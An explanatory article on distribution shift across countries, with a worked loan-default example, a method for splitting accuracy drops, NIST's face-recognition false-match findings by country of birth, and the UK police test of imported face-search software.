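# Distribution Shift When AI Systems Trained in One Country Are Deployed in Another

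## What changes when a model is used in another country

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. It is a common reason why a system trained on one country's people, records and language makes more mistakes, or different ones, in another country. For example, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model trained on taxi trips in New York City was 16.1 percentage points less accurate on trips in Bogotá.

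An exact definition takes a little notation. Let $x$ stand for the inputs: the income on a loan application, the pixels of a photo, the words of a post. Let $y$ stand for the outcome or the right answer: whether the borrower defaults, whether two photos show one person, whether the post breaks the rules. The joint distribution $p(x, y)$ tells how often each combination of input and outcome occurs in a given place. Distribution shift means that $p_{\text{home}}(x, y) \neq p_{\text{abroad}}(x, y)$. The same joint distribution factors in two ways:

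$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the mix of inputs, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each outcome given an input. In the other factorization, $p(y)$ is the share of each outcome, and $p(x \mid y)$ is the mix of inputs among cases with a given outcome. The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, standardized terms that researchers had been using inconsistently. They define covariate shift as a change in $p(x)$ while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Label shift, which they call "prior probability shift", is a change in $p(y)$ while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same, as when a disease is twice as common abroad but produces the same symptoms. Concept shift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, so the same input now goes with a different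 outcome or a different correct answer. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example: Chile and the Netherlands have different supermarket chains that are both called Jumbo, so the right reading of the name depends on where the writer lives.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "concept shift" only for cases where the relation between inputs and outcomes, $p(y \mid x)$, changes while the mix of inputs stays the same. They set aside cases where both change, which they consider rarer and impossible to solve. Moving a system between countries looks much more like the cases they set aside. Later work has mostly dropped the condition that the mix of inputs stays the same, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses "concept shift" for any change in $p(y \mid x)$. Label shift also changes $p(y \mid x)$, but only by an amount that follows from the new share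 of each outcome.

### Who the people are and what the records mean

Distribution shifts can be classified by cause as well as by mathematical form (covariate, label or concept shift). Demographic shift is a change in the population's characteristics, such as ancestry, age or language. Institutional shift is a change in records, laws, definitions or enforcement that alters what inputs and outcomes mean. Either cause can produce any of the three forms, as these invented examples show.

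| | Demographic shift | Institutional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | More applicants are young, but each is as likely to repay as a similar applicant at home | A law opens lending to people whom banks at home must turn away |
| Label shift | An older population has more cases of a cancer that looks the same on a scan | Weak debt collection makes default commoner, with the same kinds of people defaulting |
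| Concept shift | People have more schooling, schooling affects employment, and the model has no field for it | The credit registry records a default after 30 missed days instead of 90 |

The schooling example shows how a difference between populations turns into concept shift. If a trait affects the outcome, differs between the two populations, and is missing from the model's inputs, two people with identical records have different prospects in the two countries.

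The cause of a shift can be hard to identify from the data alone. If recorded incomes are lower abroad, people there may earn less, in which case the model may still be right about each of them. Or the foreign registry may record income after tax, in which case the model treats comfortable applicants as poor. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between changes in the population and faults in the pipeline that prepares the data. In its experiments, on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two generally gave better estimates of model performance. The parallel is loose because a pipeline fault is an accident and a foreign tax rule is not, but the diagnostic problem is the same.

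### A loan model with two income bands

Suppose a lender's home customers fall into two income bands of equal size. In the low band, 10% of customers default, and in the high band, 2% do, so the overall default rate is 6%. The lender's model gives each customer the default rate of their band. The lender then opens in another country.

(a) Under covariate shift, 80% of applicants abroad are in the low-income band, so the overall default rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%. The lender loses more money than at home, but the model's predictions are still correct in each band, and anyone who knew the applicants' incomes could have forecast the 8.4%.

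(b) Under label shift, the default rate doubles from 6% to 12%, while defaulters and payers keep their income profiles. Of 10,000 customers at home, 600 default (500 in the low band, 100 in the high) and 9,400 pay (4,500 low, 4,900 high). Of 10,000 abroad, 1,200 default (1,000 low, 200 high) and 8,800 pay (about 4,213 low, 4,587 high). The low band's true default rate is therefore 1,000 out of 5,213, or 19.2%, and the high band's is 200 out of 4,787, or 4.2%. The model still ranks the bands correctly, but its predicted probabilities, 10% and 2%, are about half the true rates.

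(c) Under concept shift, the bands are again equal in size and the high band still defaults at 2%, but the low band now defaults at 20%, so overall default is 11%. Reweighting the old data, the standard remedy for covariate shift, cannot reveal this change. The low band defaults at 10% in the old data whatever weight it gets, so even a sample made up entirely of low-income customers would give an overall rate of 10%, below the true 11%.

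A lender that monitored only its new applicants' incomes would be alarmed by (a), where the model is fine, and notice nothing in (c), where incomes look exactly as they do at home. In (b), it would see 52% of applicants in the low band instead of 50%. That implies an overall default rate of 6.2% if the change is a slight covariate shift and 12% if it is label shift, and the incomes fit both readings equally well. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes the general point that, under its assumptions, nobody can distinguish covariate shift from label shift using data alone.

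### The error measures

Most of these systems output a score, and they declare a match, refuse a loan or flag a post when that score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

For face recognition, the false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly declares a match, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two photos of one person that it wrongly rejects. For searches of a whole database, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match, and the true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people in it that return the right person. The same match threshold can give very different rates for different groups, including people born in different countries.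 Tom Quinn reported for the news site Digit that when Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software police use to search the Police National Database, the FPIR was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects.

Credit scoring relies more on measures of ranking. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a riskier score than a randomly chosen payer, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Gini is twice AUROC minus one, so 0 means chance. Neither measures calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 10% of the people it gives a 10% probability of default will default.

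In content moderation, precision is the share of flagged items that are truly violations, and recall is the share of true violations that the system flags. Precision depends on how common violations are, so it can differ between countries even when the system flags violating and non-violating posts at the same rates. For example, a filter that flags 90% of violating posts and 1% of other posts has a precision of 83% in a country where 5% of posts break the rules, but 31% in one where 0.5% do. Its recall is 90% in both.

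The loan example shows how far these measures can disagree.

| | Home | (a) Covariate | (b) Label | (c) Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in the low band | 50% | 80% | 52% | 50% |
| True default rate, low band | 10% | 10% | 19.2% | 20% |
| True default rate, high band | 2% | 2% | 4.2% | 2% |
| True default rate, overall | 6% | 8.4% | 12% | 11% |
| Overall rate the model predicts | 6% | 8.4% | 6.2% | 6% |
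| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

AUROC falls in (a), even though every predicted probability is correct, because most applicants are now in one band and income separates them less well. It rises in (c), even though the model predicts half the true risk for half the applicants, because the bands are now further apart in risk. A supplier quoting only AUROC would report (c) as an improvement. In (b), AUROC stays the same and only calibration gets worse. A lender that learned the new overall default rate could correct this by multiplying every applicant's predicted odds of default by about 2.1.

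### Splitting a drop in performance

Once a model does worse abroad, it helps to know how much of the drop comes from which kind of shift. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, worked out a way to do this. Call the home distribution $P$ and the foreign one $Q$. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's average error at home on people with inputs $x$, and $R_Q(x)$ its average error abroad on people with the same inputs. The difficulty is that $R_P$ and $R_Q$ are comparable only for inputs that occur in both places. So the method constructs a shared population $S$, made up mostly of the inputs common to both, and goes from home to abroad by way of it:

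$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The first term covers mild covariate shift, where the foreign country has more of the cases that were already hard at home. The second term keeps the people the same and changes only the relation between inputs and outcomes. The third term also covers covariate shift, but from inputs that are rare or absent in the home data.

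$S$ is hypothetical and can't be sampled directly, so the method reweights the real samples. An analyst trains a second model to predict, from the inputs alone, which country a record came from. If the two samples are the same size, each home record gets a weight equal to its estimated probability of being foreign, and each foreign record gets a weight equal to its estimated probability of being from home. Overall, this gives the most weight to inputs that the second model can't clearly assign to either country.

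Cai and colleagues applied this decomposition to two American states. A model trained to predict employment from West Virginia census records was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The three terms were 0.78, 6.29 and 1.35 points, and only the second, which measures change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, is large relative to its standard error of about one point. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the inputs, and when they added it, the West Virginia model reached 70% accuracy in Maryland. Other kinds of shift need different remedies. A model trained on a sample with too many people aged 25 or under improved from 69% to 80% accuracy on the general population after they reweighted its training data. A model trained only on people in that age group lost 17 points, nearly all in the third term, which covers inputs missing from the training data,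 and it needed new data.

In the loan example, the middle term is zero in (a) and accounts for the whole change in (c). It also includes the effect of label shift, unless the analyst runs the decomposition on $y$ instead of $x$, which the method allows. The method fails if the two countries share no inputs, and it compares only two places at a time. It also needs some foreign records with known outcomes, which a buyer may not have before the system goes live. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a simpler two-part split and then searches for the subgroups where performance drops most, since an average drop of a few points can hide a severe one for a particular group.

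Liu and colleagues applied the method to 169 naturally occurring shifts between places or periods, mostly American states, in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87% of them, the middle term, the changed relation between inputs and outcomes, accounted for over half of the drop. It accounted for 89% of a 10.3-point drop in predicting income from California to Puerto Rico, and for all of the drop from New York to Bogotá. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the cause, which fits the education example.

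Photos may well behave differently from tabular data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relationship to the labels does not, prevails in computer vision because people label images consistently. Consistent labels are plausible for face recognition, since whether two photos show the same person does not depend on the country. They are much less plausible for hate speech, because people in different countries can disagree about what counts as hateful.

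### Why accuracy at home does not settle accuracy abroad

Accuracy depends on both the model's skill and the make-up of the test population. In the loan example, a model that predicts that everyone will repay has no skill, but it is 94% accurate at home and 88% accurate in (b).

The model that is most accurate at home may not be the best choice abroad. Liu and colleagues tested 22 algorithms, each in 200 configurations. When they deliberately created a covariate shift by changing the mix of ages, accuracy at home explained 84% of the variation in accuracy on the target population. It explained 51% from New York to Bogotá, 19% from California to Puerto Rico, and 4% in data on road accidents in California and Oregon. The ranking of the algorithms also changed from one shift to the next. In a later version of the paper, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, algorithms designed to withstand shift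 did no better than ordinary ones.

Performance also depends on the destination country. *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026) describes models that predict childhood anemia, trained on data from several countries and tested on one left out of training. AUROC fell modestly on average, but it was 0.68–0.69 for Guatemala and below 0.62 for most models for Ghana and Liberia. The estimates for Ghana and Liberia are among the least certain.

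Collecting inputs from the new country without outcomes does not solve this problem. *Explanation Shift* (2023) cites theorems on the impossibility of predicting how much a model will degrade. In case (c), for example, incomes are identical to those at home, but the default rate is almost twice as high. Evidence from Liu and colleagues suggests that outcomes from the new country do help, and they found that even a small validation set from the target helps considerably.

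## Face recognition: false matches by country of birth

Face matchers' false non-match rates stay roughly the same across countries, but their false match rates do not, even though the right answer for a pair of photos is the same everywhere. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) found that at a single threshold, false positive rates often differed between groups of people by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. The report comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which invites developers from any country to submit algorithms, runs them on photos held by US agencies and publishes the error rates. NIST's tests are the main public evidence on how false matches vary by country of birth, because NIST knows where the people in many of these photos were born.

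### How a matcher decides

A face matcher first finds the face in a photo. A neural network then turns the face into a feature vector, a list of numbers that encodes the person's identity. The developer trained this network on photos labeled by identity, but those photos usually don't include the people it is later used on. To compare two photos, the software computes a similarity score from their vectors, and the system checks that score against the threshold.

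The score is not a probability, and each developer picks its own scale (one runs from 0 to 1, another from 300 to 10,000). A threshold is therefore meaningful only after someone has measured how often photos of two different people reach it. Usually the developer measures this in its own trials and recommends a threshold to customers. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) notes that the people in those trials may differ from the people the system is later used on. The customer then applies one threshold to everyone, because the system usually cannot adjust to the person in the photo.

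A small rise in one population's scores can multiply its FMR, as an invented example shows. Suppose that at home, scores for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 4.01 gives an FMR of 0.00003, or 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons. Abroad, the curve has the same shape but a mean of 0.5, so the same threshold gives an FMR of 0.00022, about 7 times as high. If the mean is 1, the FMR is 0.0013, or 43 times as high.

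The multiplier is so large because the threshold lies far out in the tail, where the curve falls steeply. With a lax threshold that allowed an FMR of 1% at home, the same one-point displacement would multiply false matches by only 9. So the strict settings that security applications need are also the most sensitive to a change of population. (Real score distributions are not exact bell curves, so these multipliers are only illustrations.)

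The scores of genuine pairs may also shift upward, so that fewer of them fall below the threshold. A population can therefore have more false matches and fewer false rejections at the same time. Grother and colleagues cite an earlier study, by the Florida Institute of Technology and its collaborators, in which four algorithms showed this pattern for African Americans in police mugshots. A tester who counted only false rejections would conclude that the system worked better for that group.

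### Western and East Asian algorithms

In *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011) asked whether the place an algorithm was developed affects whose faces it recognizes. They took 13 algorithms from a 2006 US government competition, five from East Asia (two from China, two from Japan, one from Korea) and eight from the West (four from Germany, two from France, two from the United States). They put the algorithms' scores on a common scale and added them up within each group to make one East Asian "fusion" and one Western one.

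Each fusion compared photos of people aged 18 to 35 shot under controlled lighting with photos shot in places such as corridors. The comparisons covered about 205,000 pairs of East Asian faces and 3.4 million pairs of Caucasian faces. At the low false match rates that security applications use, the East Asian fusion was more accurate on East Asian faces, and the Western fusion on Caucasian faces.

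A second experiment used only 40 pairs from each group, matched for sex and age, and measured accuracy across all thresholds. Both fusions did better on Caucasian faces, but the gap was much larger for the Western fusion. Twenty-six students who judged the same pairs also did relatively better on faces of their own group, and their accuracy varied less between groups than the algorithms' did.

The crossover in the first experiment is based on few errors. With 200,256 pairs of East Asian strangers, a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 is about 20 false matches. Phillips and colleagues also drew a separate error curve for each group of faces, so comparing two groups at the same false match rate means giving each its own threshold. Grother and colleagues object to this practice in academic studies generally, because deployed systems keep one threshold and separate thresholds hide jumps in false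 positives. The 2011 result therefore shows how well the algorithms could separate people once the threshold was adjusted for each group. A system that kept its home threshold would probably perform worse.

### NIST's 2019 study

Grother and colleagues kept the threshold fixed. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from US police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other photos, the researchers used country of birth. They included only 24 countries, in seven regions, that have seen little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable stand-in for ancestry.

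In the application photos, which are good frontal portraits, false positive rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, somewhat lower for those born in South Asia and Central America, and lowest for those born in Eastern Europe. For most algorithms, women had between 2 and 5 times as many false positives as men, and rates were higher for children and the elderly. A number of algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on Caucasian faces.

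The pattern was different for false negatives. Their rates ranged from under 0.5% to over 10% across algorithms, but usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3. The group with the highest rate depended on the photos. In the mugshots, Asian and American Indian people had the highest rates and Black people the lowest. In the border photos, which often miss quality standards, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest rates. The best photos produced so few false negatives that the researchers had trouble measuring any difference between groups.

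An exporter can reduce false negatives, and the gaps in them between groups, with better cameras and lighting, and a traveler whom an airport gate wrongly rejects can try again. False positive gaps persist even in near-ideal photos. Some critics fault NIST for testing on cleaner images than those in real use, and NIST replies that high false positive rates can occur even with good images. Poor images can still raise those rates. In a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) showed that false matches rise when faces turn away from the camera or when one image has very low resolution.

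The study has limits as evidence about cross-border use. Its country-by-country false positive rates come from portraits collected in US immigration offices, all in much the same format. The rates therefore reflect differences between people with the photography held roughly constant, whereas deploying a system abroad would change the cameras too. The people born in Ghana or Vietnam in the data had dealt with US immigration, and they may not be typical of people living in those countries. Grother and colleagues also did not retrain or adapt any algorithm, and they say operators do not usually adapt face recognition systems to local data.

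### Two algorithms, country by country

NIST's *Cross-race and sex false match rates in worldwide application images* (2019) covers 195 billion comparisons of people by country of birth. The study's annexes show each algorithm's results as a grid of countries, where each cell gives the false match rate (FMR) when the algorithm compares people born in one country with people born in another. The threshold for each algorithm came from a separate experiment on mugshots, where it gave an FMR of 0.00003. This is close to what happens when a country imports a system tuned on American police photos.

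The table shows the cells where both people come from the same country. The first algorithm is 3DiVi's 3divi_003, in the 2019 annex. The second is innovatrics_011, from the Slovak company Innovatrics. NIST used this algorithm as an example in its 2025 explanation, and Grother showed it again in 2026. Both algorithms have a nominal FMR of 0.00003, or 1 in 33,000.

| Both people born in | 3divi_003, men 35–50 | Multiple of Poland | innovatrics_011, men 20–35 | Multiple of Poland |
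|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 47,000 | 1 | 1 in 24,000 | 1 |
| India | 1 in 3,200 | 15 | 1 in 3,700 | 6 |
| China | 1 in 950 | 49 | 1 in 3,900 | 6 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,800 | 17 | 1 in 2,600 | 9 |
| Kenya | 1 in 1,800 | 26 | 1 in 2,700 | 9 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 650 | 72 | 1 in 1,600 | 15 |
| Ghana | 1 in 540 | 87 | 1 in 1,550 | 15 |

The age groups differ, so the two halves are only roughly comparable. The later algorithm's gaps are smaller but still large, and the countries fall in a different order. A buyer in China would be much better off with the later algorithm, while a buyer in India would notice little difference.

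These figures are for men, who have lower FMRs than women. For 3divi_003, the FMR between two women aged 35 to 50 was about 1 in 19,000 if both were born in Poland, 1 in 230 if both were born in Ghana and 1 in 46 if both were born in Somalia. The last figure is over 700 times the nominal rate. For innovatrics_011, the highest FMR NIST highlights is about 1 in 72, for women over 65 born in Nigeria, compared with roughly 1 in 1,700 for women of the same age born in Poland.

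Most false matches are between people from the same region. With the algorithm 3divi_003, men born in Ghana falsely matched men born in Nigeria about as often as they matched each other (1 in 760 against 1 in 540), but matched men born in Poland or China at most about once in a million comparisons. Tests that pair people at random therefore understate the false match rate of a system used in Accra, for example, which mostly compares Ghanaians with each other. Grother and colleagues cite a US Department of Homeland Security study of a leading commercial algorithm, in which pairing strangers of the same age, sex and race gave false positive rates 100 times as high as pairing them at random.

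### The picture in 2025 and 2026

NIST now updates its results continuously. Its *FRTE Demographics* includes a table, last updated in March 2025, of algorithms that compare one photo with another. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall FMR is 0.00003, then measures the FMR for pairs of the same sex, age group and region of birth. One column gives the highest FMR divided by the lowest across 50 groups (five regions, five age bands, two sexes). Other columns give the FMR for East Africa, East Asia or South Asia divided by the FMR for Eastern Europe. Each regional ratio is the geometric mean of ten ratios, one for each combination of age band and sex, and a value of 1 would mean parity.

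The country grid for innovatrics_011 shows some of the figures behind such a ratio. For men aged 20 to 35, one of the ten combinations, the ratio of the same-country false match rate to the geometric mean for Poland, Russia and Ukraine is about 11 for Kenya, 9 for China, Japan and Korea together, and 8 for India. Innovatrics is a leading developer, listed among the most accurate of more than 350 submissions in Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* (March 2026).

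Other leading developers report much smaller gaps. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* relays the French company Idemia's claim that Idemia-009 had near-identical false match rates across groups in NIST's 2022 results. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's database-search test. Security World Market's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* repeats the company's claim that it is also in the top tier for fairness in false positives. Companies choose which NIST numbers to publicize, but the claims fit NIST's finding that some developers have reduced the gaps since 2019.

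Measuring the overall improvement is harder. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* describes a 2022 draft follow-up report that is largely about which summary statistic to use. One statistic that an international standard now requires divides the worst group's rate by the geometric mean of all groups' rates. For the seven countries in the table above, innovatrics_011 scores 2.2 on that measure, while its worst rate is 15 times its best. Both figures are correct, but the first makes the differences between countries look smaller, so a supplier would rather quote it.

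By mid-2026 leading algorithms were extremely accurate in other respects. Grother reported using later photos of himself to search for his 2004 portrait among portraits of 12 million other people. Ten algorithms ranked it first even when the search photo showed him in full profile. He still listed demographics among the caveats to that accuracy.

### From one comparison to a database search

An FMR of 1 in 1,550 may not sound alarming, and if the system only checks whether a traveler matches a passport, the risk arises only when an impostor turns up. A database search is different, because the system compares one photo with every entry and each comparison is another chance of error. If the person is not in the database, a false hit occurs unless all $N$ comparisons stay below the threshold:

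$$\text{FPIR} = 1 - (1 - \text{FMR})^N$$

With 10,000 entries and an FMR of 0.00003, the probability of at least one false match is $1 - 0.99997^{10{,}000}$, or 26%. If the FMR is ten times as high, at 0.0003, the probability is 95%. A tenfold difference between two populations is at the low end of what Grother and colleagues found.

With the innovatrics_011 rates, a search for a young man among 10,000 of his compatriots gives a false hit 34% of the time in Poland and 99.8% of the time in Ghana. An operator would raise the threshold. To limit false hits to 1% of searches in Poland, the false match rate there would have to be about 1 in a million. If Ghana's rate stayed 15 times as high, 14% of searches there would give a false hit. The bell-curve example suggests that the multiple may grow as the threshold rises.

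The calculation makes four assumptions:

- The person is not in the database.
- The algorithm really does make $N$ separate comparisons.
- Errors in those comparisons are independent.
- Every entry is equally likely to match the person falsely.

The last one fails in any mixed database, since people rarely match strangers from other regions. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* replaces it with a sum over groups. For a person from group $i$,

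$$\text{FPIR}_i \approx \sum_j n_j\,\text{FMR}_{ij}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of entries from group $j$, and $\text{FMR}_{ij}$ is the rate at which people from the two groups falsely match. The approximation holds while the result is small. Otherwise the exact formula multiplies the chances of no match across all groups.

Suppose a database holds 9,000 young men born in Poland and 1,000 born in Ghana. At the innovatrics_011 rates, the exact formula gives a man who is not in the database a 31% chance of a false hit if he is Polish and 48% if he is Ghanaian, even though Ghanaians make up only a tenth of the entries. If the database held no Ghanaians, the Ghanaian man's risk would fall to about 1%. So the number of false hits also depends on whom the operator enrolls and whom it searches for.

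Comparisons between groups can also be distorted by how many people from each group are in the database. In examples NIST gives from its 2025 search tests, the false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. The test database held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. Dividing each group's rate by its number of women in the database, as NIST does to estimate an implied false match rate, changes the ratios to roughly 60 for East Asian women and 50 for West African women. Most of the original gap between those two groups therefore came from the smaller number of West African women in the database.

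NIST warns that the whole model fails for a "significant minority" of search algorithms. Some adjust each score based on the person's other scores in the same search, which can lower the scores of a population whose scores are all high. Others organize the entries into a graph and never make all $N$ comparisons. With some of these algorithms, the FPIR stays roughly constant as the database grows, so neither the 26% nor the 95% applies, and the gaps between groups can shrink too. The only way to find out whether an algorithm behaves this way is to run searches with it. The result may also depend on the database, since the adjustment uses the scores of whoever is in it, so a buyer with a very different set of entries may not see the same small gaps.

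Police investigators often use no threshold. The system returns, say, the 50 most similar faces, and a person reviews them. Every search for someone who isn't in the database then returns 50 wrong candidates, whatever that person's country of birth, and the outcome depends on the reviewer. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people compare faces poorly, and that their accuracy varies with their own demographics and with those of the faces.

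The threshold matters a great deal for watchlists, where nearly everyone scanned is innocent. In NIST's example, a casino scans 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 known cheats. At an FMR of 1 in a million, it should expect 5 false alarms a day. If the visitors and the cheats all came from a population with 15 times that FMR, it should expect 75.

### Does a developer's location reveal its training data?

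The obvious explanation for these gaps is that algorithms learn to tell apart the kinds of faces most common in their training data. Outsiders can't see that data, so Grother and colleagues use the developer's location as a proxy. They consider it potentially important because some Chinese algorithms have low false positive rates on East Asian faces. A later NIST summary adds that some Chinese algorithms have higher FMRs in Europe, so the reversal works in both directions. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics* drew the same inference from a milder version of the finding, that algorithms developed in Asia showed no dramatic difference between Asian and Caucasian faces.

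The crossover that Phillips and colleagues found points the same way, as does their second experiment, in which even the East Asian fusion did better on Caucasian faces. All the research groups had taken part in an earlier competition whose dataset was 70% Caucasian and 22% East Asian, and probably all of them trained on it. If so, the East Asian developers had trained on many faces from both groups, while the Western developers had trained mostly on Caucasian faces. Phillips and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, since they received only executable files and could not see the training data. They also note that the Caucasian faces in their test dataset may have been easier to tell apart.

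Neither study shows whether training data causes the differences in false match rates. A clean test would train the same network on two different mixes of faces and compare the results, but neither team trained any networks. Grother and colleagues state that they did not analyze cause and effect. NIST was more definite in 2025, when it gave two causes: developers do not train on diverse data, and they do not train algorithms to equalize false positive rates. A developer's location is, at most, evidence about the first cause. Location may also correlate with other relevant factors, such as the trials a developer uses to set its recommended threshold.

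The proxy also has limits. NIST found the reversal in only "a number of" Chinese algorithms. The reversal concerns East Asian faces, so it offers little guidance to a buyer in Kenya or Ghana. In 2019, the search algorithms with no detectable false positive differences came from Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and RealNetworks. These companies are French, Japanese, American and Russian, so the result did not depend on being in one region.

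The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that differences as small as those in the six algorithms could not exist if bias were inherent in the technology. That is right, and it means the gaps are avoidable, but it does not show that accurate algorithms in general are free of them. The six were search algorithms, and NIST found that differences in one-to-one matching usually carry over to search. The association also stresses that error rates in one-to-one algorithms are generally below 1%, but an FMR anywhere near 1% would be disastrous in a database of 10,000.

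Innovatrics is among the most accurate developers, yet its FMR is 15 times as high for Ghana as for Poland. NIST's one-to-one rankings compare false non-match rates at a set overall FMR, so an algorithm can rise in them without its FMRs becoming more equal across populations. Grother and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the main incentive for developers in NIST's tests was to reduce false negatives overall, and said they planned to report accuracy in a way that would push developers toward equal false positive rates. They advised operators to test the algorithm they use on their own images. If that is not possible for every group, NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate, which means more missed matches for everyone else.

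## Imported face recognition tested on local faces

Few countries have published tests of imported face recognition on their own residents. The most detailed come from Britain, where police search a national database with software from the German company Cognitec. Unlike NIST's comparisons by country of birth, a test in the country of use can cover the local police database and cameras, and the threshold that local officers chose.

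### Cognitec's software in the Police National Database

The Police National Database (PND) pools records from forces across the UK. It has had a face search since 2013, which was upgraded in 2021, according to the *Summary* (2025) of test results by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera, and the software compares it with about 19 million custody photos. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month. The Home Office ordered an independent test in winter 2023. Its own tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men, as Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

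For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers: 168 white, 111 Black, 98 Asian and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity. The adults came from agencies for actors and extras, and the under-18s from the Police Cadets. Each volunteer posed for mugshots and for photos on an officer's phone and an ordinary digital camera, and all but one took selfies. The laboratory mixed the volunteers' mugshots with about 180,000 real custody photos, about 30,000 for each combination of sex and the three main ethnic groups. It measured the TPIR with 3,513 searches for volunteers whose mugshot was in the database, and the FPIR with 3,914 searches for volunteers whose mugshot was not.

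With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people in the database. It had trouble with searches for people who weren't in it.

| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
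| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The FPIR for Black subjects is 4 times the white rate at a threshold of 0.70, 10 times at 0.75 and about 140 times at 0.80. This widening fits the bell-curve example, but the last ratio is very uncertain. The white FPIR of 0.04% at 0.80 represents about one false match at most in roughly 1,600 searches, and its standard error is as large as the figure itself. The widely quoted finding that Black women had almost 100 times as many false positives as white women is also very uncertain. The finding that the gap is large is secure, because the chance of seeing a gap like this if the groups had equal rates is under 0.1%.

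At a threshold of 0.90 the false matches disappear, but the software finds fewer of the people who are in the database. It found 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of white subjects and 87% of Black subjects overall, but only 83% of Black men. The laboratory considers false matches more serious than missed ones because a person the search misses is no worse off than someone who was never in the database, though the victim of the crime may disagree.

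The laboratory counts a system as equitable if groups perform alike, if the difference between them isn't statistically significant, or if it makes no practical difference to the people concerned. The significance criterion makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. At a threshold of 0.85, Black women had an FPIR of 1.2% and white subjects had no false positives, yet the laboratory judged the variation not statistically significant. With ten times as many volunteers, the same gap would probably have been significant.

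### The police choose the lower threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. According to Wilding and Boffey, the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, and reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. The Home Office published the laboratory's results in December 2025. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had heard of the bias only the week before. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called that disappointing in the office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

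Neither the Home Office nor the chiefs' council would tell the reporters which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office summary puts the chance of finding a person who is in the database at over 99% "at the operational setting used by police", and in the laboratory's results only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach 99%. If police use such a threshold, they are working in the range where the group differences are large.

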